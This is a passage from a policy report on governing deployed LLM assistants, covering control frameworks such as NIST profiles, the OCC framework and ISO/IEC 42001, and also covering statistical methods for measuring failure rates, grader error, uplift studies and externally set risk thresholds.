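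The bank still chose 300 attempts, five working days and zero successes by itself. A common list could set those values for everyone, but many lists do not. SP 800-53, NIST's main catalogue of security and privacy controls, has a penetration testing control (CA-8) with a blank for how often the organisation will test. Two organisations that adopt CA-8 can therefore test at very different intervals, but they gain an agreed activity and a written interval that an auditor can hold them to.

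### The main lists

The best-known candidates differ in what they count. Some contain controls, while others contain outcomes or topics for an examiner to raise.

| List | Scope | Size | Tiers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber AI Profile (NIST IR 8596) | Cybersecurity of AI systems, and AI in attack and defence | The 106 outcomes of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework | Three levels of priority | Preliminary draft, December 2025 |
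| Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) | Security of AI systems, by type of use | A selection for each type from over 1,000 controls and enhancements in SP 800-53 | Selection varies by type of use | Concept paper, August 2025, with overlays to follow one at a time |
| Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework | AI in financial institutions | 230 control objectives | Four stages of AI adoption | Released February 2026; voluntary |
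| OCC supervisory framework | Mainly generative and agentic AI in banks | 16 components | Illustrative risk tiers for each use | Issued 4 November 2026, for examiners |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI, in any sector | 38 controls under nine objectives | None fixed; the organisation assesses its own risks | Published December 2023; certifiable |

The Cyber AI Profile applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing cyber risk, to three tasks: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the first is specific to an LLM deployment. The profile's entries are outcomes, so somebody still has to convert them into controls that can be audited, as the bank did with MEASURE 2.7.

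COSAiS comes closer to what auditors want. A control overlay is a set of controls from an existing catalogue, chosen and adapted for one kind of system. NIST proposed five overlays, one each for generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The companion to SP 800-53, SP 800-53A, lists which documents assessors should examine, whom they should interview and what they should test. Federal security teams know both publications, so an AI overlay would fit into audits they already carry out.

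The US Treasury released the financial-services framework in February 2026. According to Watson, it adapts NIST's framework to the operations and regulation of financial institutions. An institution first answers a questionnaire about how far it has adopted AI, and the further it has, the more objectives it works through. This helps small institutions, which would find it discouraging to start with 230 objectives. But the questionnaire rates the institution as a whole, and a small bank with a single AI agent that moves money may need stronger controls on that agent than the bank's stage of adoption suggests.

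### Bank guidance on models

US banks had long worked under written expectations for models. From 2011 the main guidance was SR 11-7, which covered the risk of loss or bad decisions from faulty models. In April 2026 the OCC (2026), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it. The new version is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*.

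The new principles exclude generative and agentic models, so they don't cover a bank's LLM assistant. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, accepts that SR 11-7 suited deterministic statistical models and was slowing careful use of LLMs. It objects that regulators removed the old framework without replacing it, while examiners would keep asking questions. In November, the OCC filled part of the gap with a framework mainly for generative and agentic systems.

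### How the OCC sorts uses by risk

The OCC groups its 16 components under six pillars: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Purpose and risk determine how much control, oversight, resilience and assurance a use needs.

The process starts with documenting the system's boundary. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists what a bank may document before deployment: the system's intended and excluded uses, who or what may start it, which data and systems it can reach, which actions it can take, and the circumstances that call for human review or suspension. The Generative AI Profile leaves out harmful actions that nobody requested. A documented boundary helps with these because any action an agent takes outside it is a recorded breach, whatever the cause.

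The bank then assesses each use, and repeats the assessment after a material change. The factors that Morrison Foerster lists fall into three rough groups:

- what a failure would do: the consequence of the decision, the effect on customers and finances, and whether anyone can reverse it;
- what the system can reach: its autonomy, the scope of its permissions, the sensitivity of its data, and its links with other systems;
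- what people can find out about it: how well they can explain its outputs, and where the model and data came from.

The classification may depend on the potential consequences, the transfer of agency (how far the system decides and acts in place of a person) and the degree of human oversight. The model's technical sophistication does not determine the classification. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

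A bank can therefore give the same LLM several classifications. The invented example below ranks three uses according to the OCC's principle.

| Use | If it fails | Who acts | Oversight | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts internal memos | A wrong memo, easy to correct | Employee | Employee edits every draft | Lowest |
| Recommends refunds on disputed charges | One customer gets the wrong amount | Employee | Employee approves every refund | Middle |
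| Pays refunds of up to $500 | Many wrong payments before anyone notices | Agent | Supervisor watches the totals and can stop payments | Highest |

The last two rows show the difference between a human in the loop, who approves each action before it happens, and a human on the loop, who monitors and can intervene. Volume affects the choice, since nobody can carefully approve 400 refunds an hour. But if the supervisor checks the totals every 30 minutes, the agent could pay out 200 wrong refunds between checks, worth up to $100,000. Capping each refund at $50 reduces that exposure to $10,000. The cap makes the use less dangerous without changing the model, so the bank can reasonably classify it as lower risk.

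A higher classification leads to tighter controls. For uses with greater consequences, the OCC suggests more restrictions on autonomy, more direct human oversight, more independent validation and stronger arrangements for recovery. The refund agent might need validation by a team that did not build it and a tested way to reverse payments, neither of which the memo assistant needs. The OCC describes the tiering method and tier definitions as illustrative, and expects examiners to use judgement about each bank's size, complexity and risk profile. Two careful examiners may therefore place the refund agent in different tiers.

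### Bank supervisors and the force of a list

The OCC does not support mandatory lists. It does not expect banks to assess themselves against its framework and has created no enforceable standard. It tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and does not require banks to define a separate risk appetite for it. For instance, examiners are supposed to look at a lending model's contribution to credit risk within the bank's ordinary credit risk management. Harker (2026) likewise argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners can use their existing tools.

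A voluntary list may still become binding in practice once bank examiners use it. Morrison Foerster advises that the OCC's framework shows what examiners may consider, which gives a cautious bank a reason to prepare answers. SR 11-7 was also issued as guidance, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded that it was a rule, according to the American Banker piece. State supervisors oversee about 79% of US banks. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reported in September that their umbrella group had also published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

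A control list makes gaps easy to find, but supervisors have to be willing to act on them, and federal enforcement policy discourages this. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC adopted standards that direct examiners towards material financial risks and away from concerns about process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. Under these standards, a missing test log might draw no formal criticism unless the examiner could connect it to a likely loss. In October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap the limits on examiners because they could obstruct oversight of growing AI-enabled risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

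### ISO/IEC 42001 and mappings between lists

ISO/IEC 42001 is the only one of the five with an established certificate. Its 38 controls, listed in Annex A, cover areas such as policy, roles, data, impact assessment and suppliers. The organisation records which of them apply in a Statement of Applicability. According to Dhiman, a certificate typically lasts three years, with an audit every year. The auditor certifies how the organisation runs its AI work, so a certified bank may still have an unsafe assistant.

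Organisations subject to several lists want to do the work once, so researchers and consultants publish mappings that place related items side by side. Dhiman sorts items from ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's framework and the EU's AI Act into eight shared domains. Under human oversight, for example, the mapping groups Article 14 of the AI Act with NIST's Govern function, NIST's work on human-AI configuration and ISO's oversight controls.

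Such a row is useful for finding related evidence, but it obscures the fact that Article 14 applies to a particular high-risk system, while the ISO controls apply to the organisation. A bank could have an excellent oversight policy and pass its ISO audit, yet run a credit-scoring system that its reviewers have no practical way to overrule. The mapping would still show a match, even though the system would breach the law. Dhiman calls it a category error to treat a voluntary certificate as evidence of legal compliance. The EU plans to presume that a system complies with the law if it meets certain harmonised standards.

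Mappings can also obscure differences in what frameworks mean by "risk". The AI Act classes a credit-scoring system as high-risk because the law lists that use, whereas a bank following NIST's framework measures the risk in context and might find that little remains after safeguards. Both conclusions can be correct, and a single combined score would hide one of them. Dhiman therefore proposes one register that links each control to its sources and evidence, and keeps the legal, measured and organisational verdicts separate. The design is sensible for a bank with three auditors, although Dhiman has not yet measured how much duplicated work it saves.

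*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) works at a coarser level. It reviews 122 studies and 12 regulatory and standards documents to find out who answers for harm from an LLM application and how to trace it. From this review it develops the Layered Accountability Architecture Framework, whose four layers are ordered by distance from the model.

| Layer | NIST functions | Suggested indicator |
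|---|---|---|
| Model and its origins | Map | Completeness of disclosures about the model and its training |
| Application and guardrails | Map, Measure | Share of outputs with citations and a statement of uncertainty |
| Human oversight | Manage | How often reviewers overrule the system, and how long they take |
| Governance, audit and redress | All four | Share of incidents closed; audits completed |

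Chaturvedi and colleagues align their layers only with NIST's functions. They explain that the Generative AI Profile consists of suggested actions rather than controls, and that they relied on the link between each action and its function. The Profile also ties each action to a subcategory, however, so they could have aligned the layers with subcategories too. Alignment by function suits a design that leaves software, supplier and jurisdiction open, but it is of little use to an auditor, because a layer that "aligns with Measure" might satisfy one of that function's 22 subcategories or all of them.

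The indicators are more promising, since an auditor can count how often reviewers overrule a system. They still need interpretation, because a low count may mean that the answers are good or that the reviewers have stopped reading. The design also assumes that a person reviews each output before anyone acts on it, so it does not yet cover agents such as the one that pays refunds. Chaturvedi and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the design works.

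### Lists that go out of date

A mapping goes out of date when the texts it connects change. Chaturvedi and colleagues state that the AI Act's high-risk obligations have applied since 2 August 2026, but Dhiman reports that EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI within regulated products. A bank that planned for the earlier date would have rushed to comply before the law required it. Colorado's original AI law let companies cite NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 in their defence, but the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

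Attacks change faster than laws do. The OCC calls its framework a living document and intends to update it regularly, but this helps only if organisations notice the updates. It would be better to separate the parts of a control that last from the parts that go out of date. The regional bank's security control could keep its owner, log and audit test for years, and require that at least 100 of the 300 attempts use methods published in the past three months. This year's result would then no longer be strictly comparable with last year's, which weakens one attraction of a fixed list. The bank could keep the other 200 attempts unchanged and report the two results separately.

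### A passed audit and a safe system

Suppose the bank's testers never update their 300 attacks. The assistant learns to refuse them all, the logs are complete, and the auditor finds nothing wrong. The testers have followed the control exactly as written, but the bank would still be exposed to a new technique that succeeds on three attempts in ten, and the file would not show it.

Chaturvedi and colleagues found that studies evaluate guardrails against fixed collections of attacks, much as an auditor would check a fixed list of controls, and that these guardrails fail against attackers who adapt. Studies of human oversight mostly rely on simulations, and few test whether reviewers catch harmful outputs. The review also found that regulation is most specific about human oversight and monitoring after release, the areas with the least evidence. A list drawn up today may therefore require thousands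 of organisations to prove that they operate a safeguard before anyone has shown how much harm it prevents.

Auditors can partly answer this objection. They assess a control's design separately from its operation, and a competent auditor would ask when the team last changed the attacks. The audit test can include that question or have outsiders try their own attacks. But judging whether an attack set is good enough takes expertise in LLM security, which an auditor who works from a checklist may not have. A missing control is easier to interpret than one that passes its test. If the bank kept no logs, nobody could establish what its assistant did, and the auditor could report that without expertise in LLM security.

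The security lists also leave out much of the Generative AI Profile. Of its twelve risks, information security is clearly within the scope of the Cyber AI Profile and COSAiS. Data privacy, intellectual property and the value chain are partly within scope, through leaks, stolen secrets and compromised suppliers. Confabulation, harmful bias and excessive reliance on a system can occur without an attacker. A bank's assistant could withstand every injection attempt and pass its security audit while telling customers the wrong deadline for disputing a charge.

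Security lists are starting to cover other kinds of risk. The security organisation OWASP now includes misinformation and excessive agency in its list of the ten main LLM risks, which Chaturvedi and colleagues use in their mapping. The financial and management lists are broader still, and the OCC's components include compliance, privacy and data governance. These broader lists need pass marks for properties that are harder to test than whether an attack was blocked. An auditor can confirm that a bank tested its assistant for bias every quarter, but can't judge whether the result was acceptable without an agreed way to measure bias in that assistant's answers.

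## The case for settling measurement first

Measurement scientists would solve that problem before anyone writes a procedure or a list of controls, because they think a limit or a control means little until the organisation can say how often its system fails and how sure it is of the figure. The benefits office, for example, released its assistant after 3 wrong answers to 320 test questions, which put the estimated rate of wrong advice just inside the director's limit of 1 in 500. But 3 errors in 320 are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.7%. Even if caseworkers miss exactly a fifth of the errors, wrong advice could reach applicants on anywhere from 1 question in 1,600 to 1 in 180, so the office had followed its procedure without learning whether the assistant met the limit.

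Much of the guidance on measurement comes from NIST. In January 2026 it released a draft, AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations, in which software puts a fixed set of questions to a model and scores the answers. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, lists deployers as well as developers and outside evaluators among the intended readers. The draft covers three stages: defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. As of early December, NIST does not appear to have issued a final version. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice* (2026), a guide that builds on the draft.

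### From a definition to a set of answers

A hypothetical energy supplier's assistant holds 50,000 conversations a month about bills and tariffs. The supplier's staff first define a failure precisely enough for two people to count the same failures. A conversation fails if the assistant misstates a charge, a deadline or a customer's right under the contract. The International Network advises evaluators to write down what a definition excludes and to measure its components separately. The supplier therefore counts needless refusals separately, because an assistant that refused every question would have no failures under this definition.

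The unit of counting also matters. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong and a conversation contains four answers, about 4% of conversations will contain an error. A supplier that measures errors per answer but sets its limit per conversation would underestimate its failure rate by a factor of about four.

Next, the staff need realistic questions. They take these from the records of the existing chat service, including the spelling mistakes and half-explained problems. Only 2% of the questions are about disconnection, so a random sample of 300 would contain about six. That is too few to learn much from, and a wrong answer about disconnection could leave a home without heating. The staff can instead draw 150 disconnection questions and 150 others at random, then weight the results by each group's share of traffic. If 6% of the answers in the first group and 2% in the second fail, the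 overall failure rate is 0.02 × 6% + 0.98 × 2%, or about 2.1%. The unweighted average, 4%, would be nearly twice as high.

A public benchmark would save this work, but its questions may have been in the model's training data, which would inflate the score. It may also lack construct validity, meaning that it measures something other than the property of interest. For example, a test of general knowledge about energy markets would be weak evidence of whether the assistant reads this supplier's tariffs correctly.

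Staff often reword the system prompt until the assistant passes the test. The test questions then no longer give a fair estimate of its performance, because staff have fitted the prompt to them. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests using a handful of questions for exploration, roughly 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. With 1,200 questions, the supplier could tune on about 900 and keep 300 that nobody looks at until the final test.

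The staff also record the model version, the company that hosts it and every setting. Stanford HAI's *Request for Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute’s Draft Document* (2024) cited a study in which changing only a prompt's format shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That study is old, and newer models may be less sensitive to formatting, but the supplier can avoid the problem by testing with the same prompt and settings that its customers will get.

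### Repeated trials

An LLM chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong answer the next. Setting the model's "temperature", which controls the randomness, to zero reduces the variation but does not remove it, because the output also depends on how the host's computers batch requests. The staff therefore ask each question several times, each in a new session.

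Repeated runs can distinguish between assistants that have the same average failure rate. One assistant might always fail on the same 2% of questions, while another fails on 2% of attempts at any question. The supplier could send the first assistant's difficult questions to a person, but would not know which of the second assistant's conversations to intercept. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urges NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement for this reason. NIST's draft treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

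The researchers tested 14 models on more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but a combined measure of consistency, robustness and predictability improved only marginally. The researchers call these findings preliminary, and the tests predate the best models of late 2026. Still, a deployer has reason to repeat its consistency tests when it moves to a more capable model.

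Staff then have to decide how to combine the repeated runs. If an assistant answers correctly 70% of the time, independently on each attempt, at least one of three attempts will be right 97% of the time, and all three will be right 34% of the time. Developers often report the chance that at least one attempt is right, which suits a programmer who can try several pieces of code and keep the one that works, but a customer who asks once about a bill has only a 70% chance of getting a correct answer.

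### Grading, and correcting the grader

Billing specialists could grade 300 answers in a day or two, but not 10,000. Many organisations use a second LLM to grade answers against written criteria. The International Network recommends comparing such a grader's judgements with human judgements on a representative sample. This comparison gives the grader's sensitivity, which is the share of wrong answers it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of right answers it does not flag.

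Suppose the grader flags 5% of 10,000 answers, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. The true error rate is lower than 5%:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.05 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.78 ≈ 3.8%

Epidemiologists use the same formula for imperfect disease tests. The counts behind it are easier to follow:

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
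|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 308 | 192 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 77 | 9,423 | 9,500 |
| Total | 385 | 9,615 | 10,000 |

The grader misses 77 wrong answers. It also flags 192 right ones, which make up almost two in five of its flags, because even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when it applies to a very large number of right answers.

When failures are rare, the corrected error rate depends heavily on the grader's specificity. It would be 5.1% at 99% specificity and 1.3% at 96%. The supplier knows the specificity only from its own sample. If specialists examine 500 right answers and find that the grader flagged 10, the true specificity could lie between about 96.4% and 98.9%. The corrected error rate could then be anything from 1.8% to 5.0%, even if the other numbers were known exactly. Grading another 100,000 answers automatically would not narrow that range.

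The International Network also mentions prediction-powered inference, which combines many automated grades with a smaller number of human ones. In its simplest form, the staff measure the grader's average error on a random sample that people have also graded, and subtract it from the grader's overall average. Suppose the grader flags 5% of 10,000 answers. On a further 1,000 that people also grade, it flags 19 right answers and misses 8 wrong ones, so it overstates the error rate by 11 in 1,000. The estimate is 5% − 1.1% = 3.9%, with a margin of about 1.1 points either way. The 1,000 human grades alone would give a margin of about 1.2 points, so this grader adds very little precision. Versions that weight the grader's verdicts by their accuracy add more, but a grader this imprecise is still a poor substitute for specialists.

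People also make mistakes when they write answer keys. The Princeton researchers found errors in the key for τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, that made some agents look overconfident when they had solved the task. If the supplier's key is wrong on 1% of questions and the assistant answers them correctly, the errors add one percentage point to the measured failure rate. Staff should therefore read the failed answers before they report the rate.

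### How sure the estimate is

If the supplier's assistant completes 300 independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence, as in the regional bank's security test. A 1% rate would mean 500 failures in 50,000 conversations. For *n* independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound is roughly 3/*n*.

When some trials fail, the usual textbook formula for a margin of error works badly at such low rates. For zero failures it even gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval is more dependable. With an observed rate *p* in *n* trials, its two ends are

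[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

| Result | Observed rate | Plausible range for the true rate | Failures in 50,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 300 | 0% | up to 1.0% | up to 500 |
| 3 in 300 | 1% | 0.3% to 2.9% | 170 to 1,450 |
| 6 in 300 | 2% | 0.9% to 4.3% | 460 to 2,150 |
| 60 in 3,000 | 2% | 1.6% to 2.6% | 780 to 1,280 |

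Ten times as many trials narrow the range to about a third of its width, so precision becomes expensive quickly.

All these figures assume that the trials are independent, but test questions often are not. Suppose the 300 questions consist of five about each of 60 tariffs. If the assistant misreads a tariff, it may get all five wrong, so the fifth answer adds little information. Statisticians account for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of related questions in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With *m* = 5 and *ρ* = 0.5, the divisor is 3, and the 300 questions provide as much information as 100 unrelated ones. A clean run would then be consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%, or 1,500 conversations a month, and six failures would give a range of about 0.6% to 7%. After a clean run, the staff would have to assume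 a value for *ρ*, because they would have no failures from which to estimate it.

Repeated trials of one question are related in the same way. If *B* is the variance between questions and *W* is the variance between attempts at the same question, the variance of the average over *n* questions with *k* attempts each is *B*/*n* + *W*/(*nk*). More attempts per question reduce only the second term. For a 2% failure rate with half of the variance in each part, 300 questions asked once give a standard error of 0.8 points, while 100 questions asked three times give 1.1 points. Even asking those 100 questions a million times each would only reduce the standard error to 1.0 points. A supplier that can run 300 trials should use most of them on new questions and repeat a few to see how consistent the answers are.

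NIST based a second report, AI 800-3, on this distinction. *New Report*, NIST's February 2026 summary, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a system's performance on the exact questions in a test, and generalised accuracy is its performance on the wider set of similar questions. The supplier needs to know generalised accuracy, because its customers will not ask the 300 test questions. Estimates of generalised accuracy are less certain, and NIST found pairs of LLMs that may differ significantly on a benchmark but not on the wider set. A supplier that switched models because of a benchmark difference might therefore see no improvement in use.

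NIST proposes using generalised linear mixed models, which other sciences already use, to estimate generalised accuracy more precisely. In a simple version, the odds of a right answer depend on the LLM's ability minus the question's difficulty, and the analyst estimates both from the results of many LLMs. NIST applied the approach to 22 LLMs and three public benchmarks. The accuracy estimates were similar to simple averages but had narrower margins of error. The approach requires more assumptions than averaging does, some of which the analyst can check against the data.

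The analysis also separated *B* from *W*. A group of LLMs scored about 83% on two kinds of task, reading small tables and judging whether arguments were logically valid. Their results on the tables varied more from question to question but were more consistent on each one. In GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to the difficulty for the LLMs. The supplier's specialists may likewise misjudge which billing questions the assistant will answer wrongly, which is another reason to sample at random. However, a deployer with one LLM and six failures has too little data to gain much from mixed models.

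### Comparing the result with the tolerance

Suppose the supplier tolerates failures in 1% of conversations. The assistant passes if the whole range is below 1% and fails if it is all above. Six failures in 300 conversations give a range of 0.9% to 4.3%, which includes the limit, so the supplier needs a rule for whether an inconclusive result counts as a pass or a fail. MEASURE 2.6 does not specify how sure the organisation must be that the remaining risk is within its tolerance.

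If a system passes unless tests prove that its failure rate exceeds the limit, suppliers benefit from running small tests. One failure in 30 trials gives a range of 0.6% to 17% for the true rate, so an assistant with an observed failure rate three times the limit would pass. Requiring suppliers to show that the rate is below the limit gives them a reason to collect more evidence, and is the better rule where customers bear the harm.

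The stricter rule can reject good systems if the test is too small. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. The staff would need about 2,000 independent trials to give it an 80% chance of demonstrating a rate below 1%. This calculation, called a power analysis, should come before the test, while the supplier can still change the budget. Both the International Network and Princeton's researchers want worst cases reported where the stakes are high, since an average counts a one-cent error and a wrongful disconnection equally.

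### An LLM as a distribution of responses

Grading each answer pass or fail discards some information. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) proposes recording the whole range of a model's responses. Garcia-Lorite and Merino, who work at a bank and an insurer, run one prompt many times in fresh sessions, group answers with the same meaning, and calculate each group's share. They then change the prompt and measure how far the shares move. The method needs only the model's outputs, so a deployer can use it on a hosted model.

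In one experiment, researchers described a borrower with an income of €60,000 and debt payments of €24,000, and gave the model rules under which a ratio of 40% meant medium risk. They ran five wordings of the request 100 times each at three temperatures. The wording strongly affected how often the model answered "high risk", and asking it to review the ratio did not help. In some responses, the model gave the wrong category first and corrected it later. When the request asked for an explanation, accuracy was 100% if the graders counted the final category but lower if they counted the first, as a bank's software would if it read only the first line.

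The method can also measure a safeguard's effect. If *P*₀ is the share of unwanted answers without the safeguard and *P*₁ is the share with it, the relative reduction is 1 − *P*₁/*P*₀. Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked a model for the best music album ever and treated its most common answer, *The Dark Side of the Moon*, as the unwanted one. At the highest temperature, the model gave that answer in 82% of runs. When the prompt said that the user disliked the album, the share fell to 4%, a relative reduction of 95%. Calling the album overrated was much less effective. The supplier could use the same method to compare two versions of an instruction not to invent prices.

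Garcia-Lorite and Merino compare whole distributions using measures such as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. At the lowest temperature, the model named its favourite album in 90% of runs and another album in 10%. The word "overrated" changed this to 74% and 26%, a distance of 0.16. A deployer could repeat its baseline prompts every week, and a sudden increase in the distance would suggest that the model's supplier had changed something. The distance does not indicate whether the change is an improvement.

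The samples in the album experiment are small for some of its conclusions. At the lowest temperature, the stated dislike eliminated the unwanted answer in all 50 runs, but that result is still consistent with a true rate of almost 6%. The paper labels a shift as a change when the leading answer's share moves by more than 6 percentage points. When that share is near 88%, two samples of 50 runs from the same distribution would differ by more than 6 points in over a quarter of comparisons. The paper presents the threshold only as a description, and illustrates a statistical method for estimating the uncertainty.

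They also acknowledge that rare answers may never appear in the sample, which matters when some answers cost far more than others. If 1% of answers cost the supplier $40 and 0.01% cost $10,000, the $10,000 answers add $1.00 to the expected loss per conversation, while the $40 answers add $0.40. A hundred runs would miss the $10,000 answers 99% of the time. A thousand runs of one prompt also reveal little about any other prompt, so the method can supplement a broad sample of questions but not replace it.

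### Uplift studies and NIST's own tests

A failure rate describes the assistant, but the supplier may also want to know whether its call-centre staff give better answers with the assistant's help. This improvement is called uplift. It matters for misuse too, since the danger of a model that discusses weapons depends on how much it adds to what people could already do. On 24 November 2026, NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) released a first draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801), which is open for comment until 22 February.

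In a typical uplift study, researchers randomly assign people to work with the model or with their usual tools, such as a search engine, and compare the results. These studies are expensive because they need many participants. If staff answer 80% of questions correctly without help and 90% with it, a study that asks each person one question needs about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Asking each person ten questions reduces the number of people needed, but by less than a factor of ten, because answers from the same person are correlated.

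NIST also runs tests itself. In July 2026 it announced AI Technology Evaluation, a voluntary programme for model developers and data providers. *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST keeps the test data hidden to reduce the risk that models have trained on it. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes the hidden data as a way to get more objective results than public benchmarks provide. The first of four phases covers three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. It won't produce a score for a company's billing assistant, but the company can likewise keep its final test questions private.

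Such a company has more use for AI 200-2, a draft NIST released in August to help organisations build their own evaluations. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), from the American National Standards Institute, describes a four-stage method that starts from the organisation's own testing objectives. NIST has long expected deployers to do much of this work. In an older draft on AI measurement, it concluded that no single metric could measure all of AI and that it could not address every application itself.

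### Acting before the measurements are good

Customers need protection while scientists refine their measurement methods, which could take years. The guidance on benchmarks and uplift is still in draft. In the report on its ARIA pilot, an evaluation that combined several kinds of test data, NIST listed capturing and propagating measurement uncertainty among the areas still under development. An organisation that waited for settled methods might put off obvious safeguards, or release its system anyway and call the risk unmeasurable.

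A rough upper bound is often enough for the next decision. Suppose the supplier wants no more than 50 failed conversations a month. At 50,000 conversations a month, the failure rate must stay below 0.1%, and demonstrating that would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. After 300 trials without a failure, the supplier knows only that the rate is probably below 1%. It can still open the assistant to a tenth of its customers, because 1% of 5,000 conversations is 50. Specialists then review a random 3,000 of those conversations, which takes about 50 hours at a minute each. If they find no failures, the upper bound falls to 0.1% and the supplier can open the assistant to everyone. If they find one, the bound is about 0.16%, which is low enough for roughly 30,000 conversations a month. The calculation holds only while the model, the instructions and the kinds of question stay the same, so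 the supplier would have to return to a smaller release after a model update.

Bounds of this kind do not help with rare disasters. To show that a failure happens less than once in a million conversations, the supplier would need about three million trials without a failure, or five years of its traffic. Some safeguards are worth having at any plausible failure rate. A customer who smells gas may describe it to the billing assistant, and a wrong answer could be fatal. The supplier can use ordinary software to detect such messages and show the emergency number before the model replies. The software will miss some wordings. Measuring how many would help the supplier improve it, but the supplier has no reason to wait for that measurement before switching it on.

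## The case for risk limits set outside the organisation

With better measurement, the energy supplier would know how often its assistant fails, but not how many failures are acceptable. The supplier chose the limit of 50 failed conversations a month, and its customers bear most of the consequences. Suppose the assistant saves $30,000 a month in staff time, and each failure costs a customer $1,000 on average. At that limit, if customers recover a tenth of their losses, the supplier pays out $5,000 and gains $25,000, while its customers lose $45,000. The supplier therefore has a reason to run a system that does more harm than good, even with perfect measurements.

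The risks that organisations accept individually also add up. The county benefits office accepted an expected 39 cases of wrong advice a year. If 500 such offices rent the same model and each makes the same decision, 19,500 families a year get wrong advice, a total that nobody approved. A fault in the shared model could also affect all 500 offices in the same week.

People who want outsiders to set the limit disagree about how binding it should be. Some want organisations to adopt common thresholds voluntarily. Others want a public authority to grant or refuse permission, or want the law to penalise organisations that do not comply.

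### Common thresholds in the Berkeley profile

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a detailed voluntary proposal from the University of California, Berkeley, adapts NIST's framework for the developers of the largest general-purpose models. It also applies to research models and to models that a company keeps for its own staff, since people with access could misuse those too. Barrett and colleagues expect deployers, a secondary audience, to face only small costs because only some of the guidance concerns them.

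The Berkeley profile picks out 11 of NIST's subcategories as the minimum that its users should address.

| High-priority step | Subcategories |
|---|---|
| Check or update all the steps below before deciding whether to go ahead | MANAGE 1.1 |
| Take on the risk work that the organisation is best placed to do | GOVERN 2.1 |
| Set thresholds that rule out unacceptable risks | MAP 1.5 |
| Identify foreseeable uses, misuses and abuses | MAP 1.1 |
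| Work out whether the model could cause significant, severe or catastrophic harm | MAP 5.1 |
| Use red-teaming to look for dangerous capabilities and weaknesses | MEASURE 1.1 |
| Track important risks even if nobody can measure them yet | MEASURE 1.1, MEASURE 3.2 |
| Apply safeguards such as independent audits and staged release | MANAGE 1.3, 2.3 and 2.4 |
| Report risks to customers, regulators and affected communities | GOVERN 4.2 |

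The profile's main addition concerns MAP 1.5, on risk tolerance. Barrett and colleagues want thresholds that rule out any substantial chance of significant, severe or catastrophic outcomes without adequate safeguards. These should reflect widely shared views of what is unacceptable to users, communities and society, as well as the organisation's own tolerance. In one of their examples, a developer would not build or deploy an agent that can cause physical or psychological harm and has a substantial chance of departing from human intentions in ways nobody can adequately prevent or detect.

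They also suggest a margin of safety between the worst plausible failure and the threshold, like those engineers use in other fields. Suppose a developer decides that a model must not complete more than 30% of a set of network attacks. The model completes 22% in tests, so the developer releases it. Customers then connect it to better tools, and the rate rises to 32%. With a margin of ten percentage points, the developer would have required a result below 20% and held the model back.

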